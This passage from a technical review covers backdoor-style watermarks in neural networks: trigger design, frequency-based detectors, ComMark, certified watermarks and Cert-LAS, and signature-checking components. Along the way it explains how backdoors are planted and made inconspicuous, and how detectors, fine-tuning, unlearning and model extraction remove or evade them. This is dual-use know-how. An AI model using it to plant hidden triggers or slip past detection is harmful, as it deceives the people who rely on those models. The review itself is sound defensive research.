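An owner cannot choose a trigger's size and frequencies independently. A solid patch w pixels wide has most of its strength at frequencies up to about 1/w cycles per pixel. This limit is 1/16 for a patch 16 pixels wide, but 1/3 for one 3 pixels wide, which is not far from 1/2, the highest frequency an image can hold. A small patch therefore always contains high frequencies.

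Zeng and colleagues attribute their detector's success on many kinds of trigger to the high frequencies that triggers add. In natural images, the average strength of a frequency f falls roughly as 1/f², so there is little high-frequency content. A patch adds its own frequencies to the image, and blending in a second picture adds high frequencies by making neighbouring pixels less alike. On CIFAR-10, the detector caught 90.5% of images with a white square, a kind of trigger that usually survives JPEG compression. The classifier can probably still recognise the square from its low frequencies, while the detector picks up the high frequencies at its edges.

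The detector is less useful to a thief who lacks suitable images. When Zeng and colleagues trained it on CIFAR-10 and applied it to traffic signs, it caught nearly all the triggers. But going by their accuracy figures, it also flagged about 63% of ordinary images. Further training on 100 clean images of traffic signs reduced that share to about 17% for most triggers.

An owner might try to avoid detection by filtering out the high frequencies from a trigger. Zeng and colleagues did this with random patches and natural pictures, but the resulting triggers worked on only 75.5% of images on average. Task accuracy was 76.3%, compared with 85.5% for a network without a backdoor. They also built a smooth trigger in steps, which worked on 97.3% of images with a task accuracy of 84.5%. At each step, they calculated a change that would push an image towards the target label, removed the change's high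 frequencies and added the rest to the trigger.

This method searches for a pattern that already misleads a network without a backdoor, so unmarked models might return the target label too. That is a problem for a watermark, but not for someone planting a backdoor. Smooth triggers can also still be detected. After further training on images with the smooth trigger, the detector distinguished such images from clean ones with 82.5% accuracy. It also caught 89.4% of images with simpler filtered triggers that it had not been trained on.

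*Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain* (2022) describes a method that sets frequency and visibility separately. It selects frequencies that withstand filtering, then limits their strength so that people do not notice the change.

### Distance from ordinary images

Anomaly detectors can sometimes pick out trigger samples made from ordinary images. MEA-Defender makes each sample by joining two such images. On CIFAR-10, neither detector used by Yang and colleagues flagged any of these samples. But on VGGFace, a collection of face photographs, Local Outlier Factor flagged 46% of them, compared with 19% of ordinary images. This may be because two joined faces look more unusual than two joined small photographs of objects.

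A trigger's distance from ordinary images has no consistent effect on whether it survives copying. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, abstract pictures kept a success rate of 57% in a copy trained on ordinary images, and text triggers kept 15%. But the copy that kept the abstract pictures had a task accuracy of only 52%, so the result does not show that the watermark would survive in a useful copy. Lukas and colleagues had earlier found that copying with the original images removed both types of trigger.

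### Shared patterns and labels

A single pattern and label give a reconstruction search one consistent target. Qiu and colleagues suggest that spreading the trigger samples over several labels undermines the assumptions behind such searches. However, Ngo and colleagues usually found faster forgetting with several labels.

Even triggers that all look different are open to the capsulation attack if a public method generates them. Li and Wang (2022), in *Knowledge-Free Black-Box Watermark and Ownership Proof for Image Classification Neural Networks*, therefore move each trigger slightly away from its standard form. They choose the new version P to

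minimise over P: ℓ(c, M(P)) + λ‖P − T‖²

Here T is the standard trigger, c is its target label, and M is the network after simulated fine-tuning. The first term favours versions that keep their label after fine-tuning, and the second keeps them close to T. A judge accepts a version only if it differs from T by at most a fixed amount. A larger limit makes the triggers harder to filter but also gives a false claimant more freedom to adjust images until someone else's network returns the desired labels.

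### Tolerance against secrecy

A small example shows the conflict between surviving query changes and resisting reconstruction. Suppose a trigger is a 3×3 square in which each pixel is black or white. There are 2⁹ = 512 patterns and 30 × 30 = 900 positions in a 32×32 image, so there are 460,800 possible triggers. The owner picks one that lies well inside the image.

A thief now shifts every query by up to 4 pixels horizontally and vertically. If the network accepts the trigger at distances of up to r pixels in each direction, the trigger survives a shift of d pixels only if

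d ≤ r

To survive every shift, the trigger needs r = 4. It then works in 9 × 9 = 81 positions, which also makes it easier to guess:

| What the network accepts | Triggers that work | Chance of a correct guess | Survives all the shifts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact position and pattern | 1 | 1 in 460,800 | No |
| Exact position, up to 2 wrong pixels | 46 | 1 in 10,017 | No |
| Positions within 4 pixels, exact pattern | 81 | 1 in 5,689 | Yes |
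| Positions within 4 pixels, up to 2 wrong pixels | 3,726 | 1 in 124 | Yes |

These odds don't measure a real attacker's effort, but a larger target should still be easier to find. SEW's narrow trigger, for example, resisted reconstruction, but noisy queries cut its success rate to 15%.

The trigger in the third row of the table is a compromise. It tolerates movement but not a different pattern, so it survives the shifts with far fewer working alternatives than the trigger in the last row. An owner can therefore make a trigger tolerant of the changes a thief is likely to make and of little else, but this works only for changes the owner foresaw. If the thief mirrors the queries, an asymmetrical pattern no longer matches, however far the network allows it to move.

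### Training for expected changes

Li and colleagues created this kind of selective tolerance with the technique that Guo and colleagues call watermark augmentation:

minimise over θ: L(θ; D_task) + average over s of L(θ; T_s(D_trigger))

T_s is a transformation with setting s, such as the number of pixels by which it shrinks an image. Trying every setting would take too long, so one was picked at random for each image. The transformations were mirroring and shrinking by up to 4 pixels. The solid patch then had a 100% success rate on both networks under mirroring and under shrinking by 2 or 4 pixels.

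When Li and colleagues shrank the images by more than 4 pixels, success rates dropped steeply. Tolerating a wider range of shrinking also required more trigger images. The symmetrical pattern, which they had put on fewer images than the patches, became less reliable even on unaltered queries as the range of shrinking in training increased. They did not test whether Neural Cleanse could find the more tolerant triggers more easily.

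A network trained on altered triggers can also tolerate similar changes that were not used in training. Li and colleagues printed images with the trigger and photographed them from different distances. The network trained on transformed triggers returned the target label for every photograph they show, while the ordinary backdoored network returned the true labels. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) also connects digital transformations to photographs. A few photographs are limited evidence, however, and in tests by Guo and colleagues, training on rotated triggers did not make the patch resist warping.

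A transformation can also serve as the trigger. In *BATT* (2022), a backdoor method, the network gives the target label to images that have been spatially transformed in a particular way, such as rotated by a certain angle. A filter has no added pattern to remove. But if the thief rotates every query, that rotation adds to the secret angle, so the network has to accept a range of angles around the secret one for the trigger to still work. A wider range tolerates larger rotations but is easier to discover and more likely to include an ordinary customer's tilted photograph.

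### Does every fixed trigger have to fail?

Restoring the original photograph disables any trigger pattern added to it, because a deterministic network will give the restored photograph the same label it gave the original. But the thief does not know the pattern, so they have to approximate this restoration without damaging other images. They can try this with an autoencoder, which worked against the Noise design on CIFAR-10.

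No known theorem shows that a thief can always find such a change without losing too much accuracy, or that every fixed trigger must fail against some practical attack. The restoration argument also does not apply to an ordinary photograph with a wrong label, since there is no earlier version to restore. To defeat such a trigger, the thief has to change how the network responds to the photograph, or alter the photograph enough that the network returns its true label.

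## Can better triggers and training against simulated attacks close the gaps?

Many of a trigger's weaknesses come from its design, but an owner can also prepare the network for attacks during training. ComMark, which Yang and colleagues released in December 2025 and presented at a multimedia conference in June 2026, combines trigger design with this kind of training. Other researchers have looked for a mathematical guarantee, given every trigger sample its own pattern, or moved the watermark out of the network.

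### A trigger made by removing detail

Faint triggers usually lie in an image's fine detail, which compression discards. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes this conflict and mentions earlier backdoors that used compression traces as their trigger. ComMark applies the same idea to watermarks.

To make a trigger sample, the owner rounds a photograph's frequency coefficients as JPEG does at quality 90, then converts the result back into an image. The rounding steps at that quality are a fifth of those in the standard JPEG table. Rounding sets a brightness coefficient at the highest frequency to zero if its magnitude is below 9.9, but changes one at the lowest horizontal frequency by at most 1.1. The owner does this to 10% of the training images and gives them all the same target label.

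The training loss has four parts:

L = L_task + L_trigger + L_altered + 0.1 × L_similarity

The first two terms are the usual ones for ordinary images and trigger samples. For the third, the owner picks half of each group in every epoch and divides these images among ten changes: cropping, rotation, scaling, noise, blurring, altered brightness, fewer brightness levels, fewer colours, JPEG2000 compression and WEBP compression. Altered trigger samples keep the target label, and altered ordinary images keep their true labels, so the network learns to recognise altered triggers without mistaking altered ordinary images for them.

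The fourth part compares pairs of images:

L_similarity = average over pairs of ½ [s d² + (1 − s) max(1 − d, 0)²]

Here s is 1 if the two images have the same label and 0 otherwise, and d is the distance between the network's internal representations of them. The loss pulls the representations together if the labels match and otherwise pushes them apart until d is at least 1. Trigger samples end up close to ordinary images of the target class, as they do in entangled watermarks.

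### What the simulated changes add

Yang and colleagues also trained networks without the third term. The table compares the two versions on CIFAR-10. Its last two columns show how many ordinary images received the target label after the same change:

| Change | Trigger success, without simulation | Trigger success, with simulation | Ordinary images, without simulation | Ordinary images, with simulation |
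|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | 98.7% | 99.9% | 17.3% | 10.3% |
| Rotation | 99.2% | 100% | 13.0% | 9.7% |
| Scaling | 98.3% | 100% | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Brightness | 92.7% | 100% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Noise | 99.8% | 100% | 29.9% | 9.7% |
| Blurring | 83.2% | 98.8% | 15.7% | 10.3% |
| Fewer brightness levels | 100% | 100% | 34.9% | 16.5% |
| Fewer colours | 99.9% | 100% | 16.2% | 9.8% |
| JPEG2000 | 82.6% | 95.3% | 35.0% | 14.5% |
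| WEBP | 55.8% | 88.6% | 28.0% | 19.0% |

An unmarked network gave the target label to 9.5% of the trigger samples, close to the 10% of images that belong to each of the ten classes. Values near 10% in the last column therefore mean no false triggering.

Training with simulated changes helped most against compression and blurring. Against most of the others, the trigger already had a success rate of 98% or more without it. The success rates without simulated changes are the better guide to unforeseen changes, since the simulation covered all ten changes in the table. The eleventh change in Yang and colleagues' tests, ordinary JPEG compression, was absent from the training, but it is hardly an independent test of this trigger because compressing a trigger sample again should leave it a trigger sample.

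It is unclear what the network recognises. Blurring typically removes more fine detail than JPEG at quality 90, yet even without simulated changes in training, only 15.7% of the blurred ordinary images received the target label, so missing detail alone is evidently not enough. JPEG also leaves coefficients at exact multiples of the quantisation steps and faint edges between blocks, which would be more distinctive. But rotation and scaling should smear both traces, and they hardly lowered the success rate. The result for noise is also puzzling. The trigger typically changes a pixel by less than 2 grey levels, so noise of 10 levels would be more than five times as strong as the trigger. Either the noise was weak or the network relies on some trace that survives it.

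Yang and colleagues also varied the compression quality and found little effect on the success rate. They conclude that the network learns to recognise compression in general rather than particular pixel changes. If they trained and tested each network at the same quality, as is usual, the result shows only that many quality settings can serve as a trigger. A network trained at quality 90 might still fail to respond to an image compressed at quality 70.

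### Would an ordinary JPEG file set off the trigger?

Most cameras and many websites save photographs as JPEG files, so false triggering could affect the owner's customers. Yang and colleagues tested the ten changes in the table for false triggering, but they did not test ordinary JPEG files, so whether those files cause it can only be inferred.

A program that saves an image at quality 90 performs nearly the same rounding, often with the same tables. If the image is already the size the network expects, the file would probably work as a trigger sample. Most photographs are much larger, and the service shrinks them first. Shrinking a picture from 3,000 to 224 pixels wide merges about 180 pixels into each new one, which should erase most traces of the rounding. The face-recognition results support this indirectly. The VGGFace pictures come from the web, where JPEG is the normal format, yet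 the marked network classified them almost as accurately as an unmarked one (51.8% against 52.4%). The risk is greatest for thumbnails and for apps that shrink and then compress a photograph before sending it to the classifier.

If such files set off the trigger, a thief could not defeat the watermark by JPEG-compressing queries at similar quality, because the service would then return the target label to every customer. But anyone with an image editor could make working trigger samples, so the owner would need a dated commitment to prove they chose the trigger first.

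It would also be hard to make the trigger both covert and reliable. If few ordinary queries carry JPEG traces at the network's input size, an operator can use those traces to screen out the owner's queries. If many do, the owner's queries blend in, but ordinary queries often trigger the watermark by accident.

Yang and colleagues extended ComMark to sound, video and text, where the same question arises. They use the compression steps of MP3 for sound and H.264 for video, both everyday formats. For text, they delete determiners, auxiliary verbs, coordinating conjunctions and adjectives. Headlines often omit determiners and auxiliary verbs too, so a news-topic classifier might mistake some headlines for triggers.

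### Fine-tuning and copying ComMark

On CIFAR-10, ComMark kept a success rate of 98.1% after 100 epochs of fine-tuning, but Yang and colleagues updated only the last layer, which leaves more than 99.9% of a ResNet-18's weights unchanged. The watermark also kept a success rate above 95% after they pruned 90% of the weights.

An attacker who knows the method could attack the watermark much more directly by saving ordinary photographs as JPEG files at the network's input size, keeping the correct labels, and fine-tuning every layer on them. This amounts to unlearning with the genuine trigger, so the attacker would not need to reconstruct it. In the Neural Cleanse tests, unlearning with the genuine trigger cut the backdoors' success rate to 1.4% or less. A legitimate customer might also weaken the watermark by accident, because some developers routinely add compressed images to their training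 data.

The evidence on extraction is mixed. In the attack called Knockoff, the thief makes the copy with images from some other source. These are the results for ComMark when the service returned confidence scores:

| Task | Images used as queries | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Success rate in the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 88.1% | 77.6% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 88.1% | 72.3% | 98.9% |
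| CIFAR-100 | Public substitutes | 65.1% | 48.2% | 99.6% |
| VGGFace | Public substitutes | 51.8% | 15.6% | 99.8% |
| Traffic signs | Public substitutes | 94.1% | 4.7% | 100% |

The CIFAR rows show that the watermark can pass to a copy that has learned much of the task. (A second table lists the first copy's accuracy as 88.1%, the same as the original's, which is probably an error.) But even the best copy is more than 10 percentage points less accurate than the original, so none would count as a successful theft under the five-point limit that Lukas and colleagues used.

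The traffic-sign copy is useless, so its success rate of 100% is no evidence that the watermark survives a theft that yields a usable network. Copies of networks with the Noise watermark had the same pattern on this dataset, with accuracies below 5% and success rates above 92%. The evidence for MEA-Defender is much stronger. In the same attack, the copy of the network with this watermark classified 89.7% of the signs correctly, against 94.0% for the original, and returned the target label for 98.1% of the trigger samples.

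Yang and colleagues also let a thief add a rival watermark, a coloured square. The rival mark disappeared while ComMark survived. But the thief taught the copy the square first, with 20% of the queries, and then continued the extraction with the other 80%, which allowed the later training to erase the square. A sensible thief would copy the network first and add the square afterwards.

### Rehearsing other attacks

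Owners can simulate fine-tuning during training, as well as altered queries. In *Black-Box Watermark Method Based on Vision Reasoning*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) alternate two phases to train WaViR, a watermark for networks that turn one image into another. In the first phase, the network learns its task and the trigger samples together. In the second, it trains on ordinary images alone, as it would under fine-tuning. Liu, Hu and colleagues report that the resulting watermark resists fine-tuning.

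Training against simulated attacks lowers image quality somewhat. On a network that removes rain from photographs, the watermark alone lowered PSNR from 34.7 to 32.0 dB, and adding simulated fine-tuning lowered it to 31.4 dB. Liu, Hu and colleagues call the decrease minor, but PSNR is logarithmic, and the total loss of 3.35 dB means the mean squared error slightly more than doubled.

*T2S* (2026) uses rehearsal to make a watermark resist extraction. It also explains that owners have an advantage over someone planting a backdoor, because owners usually control the whole training process and can choose any trigger. A backdoor has to stay inconspicuous, and the person planting it may have no access to the model.

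However, preparation does not make all triggers equally robust. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) tested three triggers designed to survive compression on CIFAR-10. After JPEG compression, two still worked on more than 99% of images, but the third worked on only 82%. On face photographs, a Gaussian-noise trigger worked poorly when the compression quality fell below 50, while the others remained effective.

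### A guarantee against changes to the weights

Training against a simulated attack protects, at best, against similar attacks. In *Certified Neural Network Watermarks with Randomized Smoothing*, Bansal, Chiang and colleagues (2022) sought a guarantee that covers every change to the weights up to a certain size.

Their check makes many copies of the suspect network, adds different Gaussian noise to the weights of each, and takes the median of their watermark success rates. Small changes to the weights cannot move this median very far, because the cloud of noisy networks around the changed weights largely overlaps the cloud around the original ones. If the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the attacker moves the weights by less than ε, then

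median success rate after the attack ≥ q-th quantile before the attack, with q = Φ(−ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ε equals σ, q is about 16%. Suppose 84% of the noisy copies of the original network have a success rate of at least 51%. No attack of that size can then push the median below 51%.

To raise these values, the owner adds noise to the weights during training as well, with a standard deviation that rises step by step from 0 to 1, and teaches the noisy networks the target labels. With 10,000 noisy copies for each check, Bansal and colleagues could guarantee the following success rates:

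| Distance the weights may move | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Content | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10, Noise | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Unrelated | 100% | 100% | 97% | 35% | 0% |
| MNIST, Content | 95% | 47% | 3% | 0% | 0% |

Task accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.3% to 86.0%. Raising the noise level from 1 to 1.2 increased the guarantee for Content at a distance of 1.0 from 51% to 98% and lowered accuracy to 84.2%.

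Ordinary fine-tuning moves the weights much further. Bansal and colleagues found that the first epoch on CIFAR-10 moved them by 2.9 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and by 19.9 at a rate of 0.001, so the weights leave the guaranteed region well before the epoch ends. More noise cannot solve this, because a region wide enough to cover fine-tuning would also include countless ruined networks, and the guarantee would have to hold for all of them. When Bansal and colleagues moved the weights of a CIFAR-10 network by 1.8 in the most damaging direction they found, task accuracy dropped to 8%. Fine-tuning can move the weights ten times as far because it moves them in a direction that keeps the network accurate.

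The watermark can outlast its guarantee, but this depends on how the owner checks it. These are the success rates of the Content trigger on CIFAR-10 after 50 epochs. In the second and third attacks, the thief starts from the stolen weights and trains on labels from the original network:

| Attack | Standard watermark, normal queries | Certified watermark, normal queries | Certified watermark, noisy copies |
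|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 14% | 11% | 100% |
| Training on the network's own labels | 30% | 81% | 100% |
| The same with a high learning rate and a penalty on large weights | 8% | 27% | 0% |

After fine-tuning, the certified watermark did no better than the standard one when checked through normal queries. The 100% result for noisy copies would need to be compared with results for unmarked networks under the same noise, because all the trigger samples share one label and a badly disturbed network might return that label for every input.

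### Cert-LAS and image generators

*Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends certified watermarks to Stable Diffusion v1.4, a text-to-image model, and does compare the suspect model with an unmarked one. The watermark needs no secret prompt. The owner keeps a second copy of Stable Diffusion private and uses it to classify images as cats or dogs. Training then changes the generator's cat pictures very slightly, until the private classifier assigns "dog" a probability of about 55%. Another loss term keeps the pictures looking the same to people.

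To check a suspect model, a trusted authority obtains its weights and repeatedly adds noise to them. It generates pictures from the class prompt and measures the share that the private classifier assigns to the class chosen for the watermark. A statistical test compares this share with the share for an unmarked generator.

Bansal and colleagues used the same noise level for all weights. Cert-LAS assigns more noise to layers that move more during fine-tuning:

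sensitivity of a layer = average change in that layer / mean of this average across all layers

The noise in each layer is proportional to its sensitivity, with the overall amount held constant. Distances are also relative to the noise:

distance = √(sum over layers of ‖δ_l‖² / σ_l²)

where δ_l is the change to the weights of layer l and σ_l is the noise level there. The guaranteed distance was 1.48 at the basic noise level, compared with 0.81 for uniform noise. With 1.2 times as much noise it was 1.68 against 0.45, and with 1.4 times as much it was 1.43 against 0.

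These numbers are smaller than they look. The basic noise level is 0.01, and the part of Stable Diffusion that carries the watermark has roughly 860 million weights. Changing every weight by 0.0000005 is therefore enough to reach a distance of 1.48. Qi and colleagues measured the layers' sensitivity with a learning rate of 0.00001. At that rate, the first step of Adam, a common training algorithm, would change most weights by about 20 times 0.0000005.

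In practice, the watermark survived far more than the guarantee covers. After 2,000 steps of fine-tuning all the weights, the noisy check still detected it in at least 99% of the images, with a false alarm rate of one in a million. Qi and colleagues then changed the weights deliberately to remove the watermark, limiting the total Euclidean distance. SleeperMark, in the table, is an earlier watermark for the same kind of model that uses a secret text trigger:

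| Distance the attacker may move the weights | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SleeperMark | 99.9% | 86.1% | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cert-LAS, checked with noise | 100% | 100% | 98.4% | 96.5% |
| Cert-LAS, checked without noise | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

To resist this attack, Cert-LAS needs a verifier who has the weights and can add noise to them. Without the noise, it failed at the smallest distance, where SleeperMark still worked almost perfectly. The 96.5% also comes from a test that uses the classifier's exact confidence. When Qi and colleagues counted only predicted labels, as the guarantee does, the success rate at a distance of 0.8 was about 67%.

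### Why the guarantee does not cover queries or copies

The success rate depends on both the weights and the trigger samples, but the proof by Bansal and colleagues allows only the weights to change. A thief who rotates every query leaves the weights unchanged, so the guarantee still holds for the original trigger samples, but the network never receives them. An authority that has the weights can avoid this problem by running the model itself. An owner who has to use the thief's interface has no guarantee, because they can neither bypass the rotation nor add the required noise to the weights.

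In extraction, the thief starts from new random weights, which lie far outside any guaranteed region. If the copy has a different architecture, the distance between the two sets of weights is undefined. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their watermark does not resist copying from scratch. In later tests by Zhu and colleagues, a watermark of this type had a success rate of only 6% in a copy.

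### Triggers that differ from sample to sample

*Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory* (2024) notes that newer schemes vary their triggers to make them harder to reconstruct, or entangle them with the task so that copies of the model inherit them.

An owner does not have to store a large collection of different triggers. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) applies the approach of Adi and colleagues to classifiers that represent data as very long vectors. A secret key generates all the trigger inputs, each with its own pseudorandom label, and the owner publishes a time-stamped hash of the key before releasing the model. To make the classifier learn such unrelated exceptions, the owner repeats each of the K triggers

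R = max(1, ⌈ρN/K⌉)

times, where N is the number of ordinary training examples and ρ sets the size of the repeated trigger set relative to them. With 60,000 examples, 100 triggers and a share of 1%, each trigger appears six times.

WaViR varies the expected answer instead. The owner cuts each row of a photograph into blocks of 32 pixels and, separately for each colour, combines the block's values with a secret key. The hash function SHA-256 turns them into 256 bits, which give 32 new pixel values. The resulting image looks like random noise, and the network learns to produce it from the photograph. The owner claims the model if its output and the hashed image have a structural similarity (SSIM) of at least 0.9.

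This makes false ownership claims difficult. A thief can search for an input that makes the network produce a chosen output, but that output would also have to be the input's hash, and SHA-256 is practically impossible to reverse. However, an operator could easily notice when a rain-removal program returns an image of pure noise, and withhold the image.

Varying the triggers does not protect a watermark against extraction, because a network can memorise each trigger separately, and its answers to ordinary queries then contain no information about them. BlindMark's hidden logo changes every photograph slightly differently, and margin-based watermarks have no common pattern. In the copies made by Yang and colleagues' six extraction attacks on CIFAR-10, BlindMark had success rates of 11% to 18% and margin-based watermarks 11% to 14%, both close to the 10% expected from guessing.

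Variation does not reliably stop removal either. Neural Dehydration removed ISSBA, for example, although its pattern differs from image to image.

### A digital signature beside the network

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, add a separate component that checks digital signatures instead of training the watermark into the network. The owner signs images with a private key, and the component verifies the signatures with a public key, which cannot create them. If an image has a valid signature, the component replaces the network's answer with the target label. Otherwise it passes the normal answer through.

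One design, which relies on signed trigger images, used 100 images of handwritten digits and calculated each one's target label from the image and a secret key. The system returned all the target labels when the signatures were valid, but without them it matched only 14% on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. Task accuracy did not change because the network's weights stayed the same. This design prevents forgery better than any trained trigger, since even someone who has seen signed images cannot sign a new one without the private key.

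However, the signature covers the exact bytes of the image, so compressing or cropping the image, or altering a single pixel, makes the signature invalid. The owner also needs a way to submit the signature, and a thief's website is unlikely to offer a field for it. In a related attack, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra show how to hide a signature in the least significant bits of the pixels, but one wrong pixel stops that from working too. Extracting and checking the longer of two signature types took up to 25.8 times as long as classifying the image.

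Their proof that the watermark is permanent covers every change to the classifier, including fine-tuning and pruning, but assumes that the signature checker stays as it is. A thief who has the files can delete the checker. The classifier stays just as accurate and runs faster, so this removal has fewer drawbacks for the thief than any attack on a trained watermark. The thief can also leave the checker in place and train a copy on the classifier's answers, as Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra acknowledge. They suggest limiting the number of queries or requiring users to identify themselves, which could slow down copying through the owner's service.

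The component would be harder to delete if the owner could hide it among the network's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues, whose 2022 theory inspired the proposal, describe a backdoor that even someone inspecting the weights cannot detect. But according to Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, that construction applies only to models trained with random Fourier features, a technique often of little relevance to modern machine learning.
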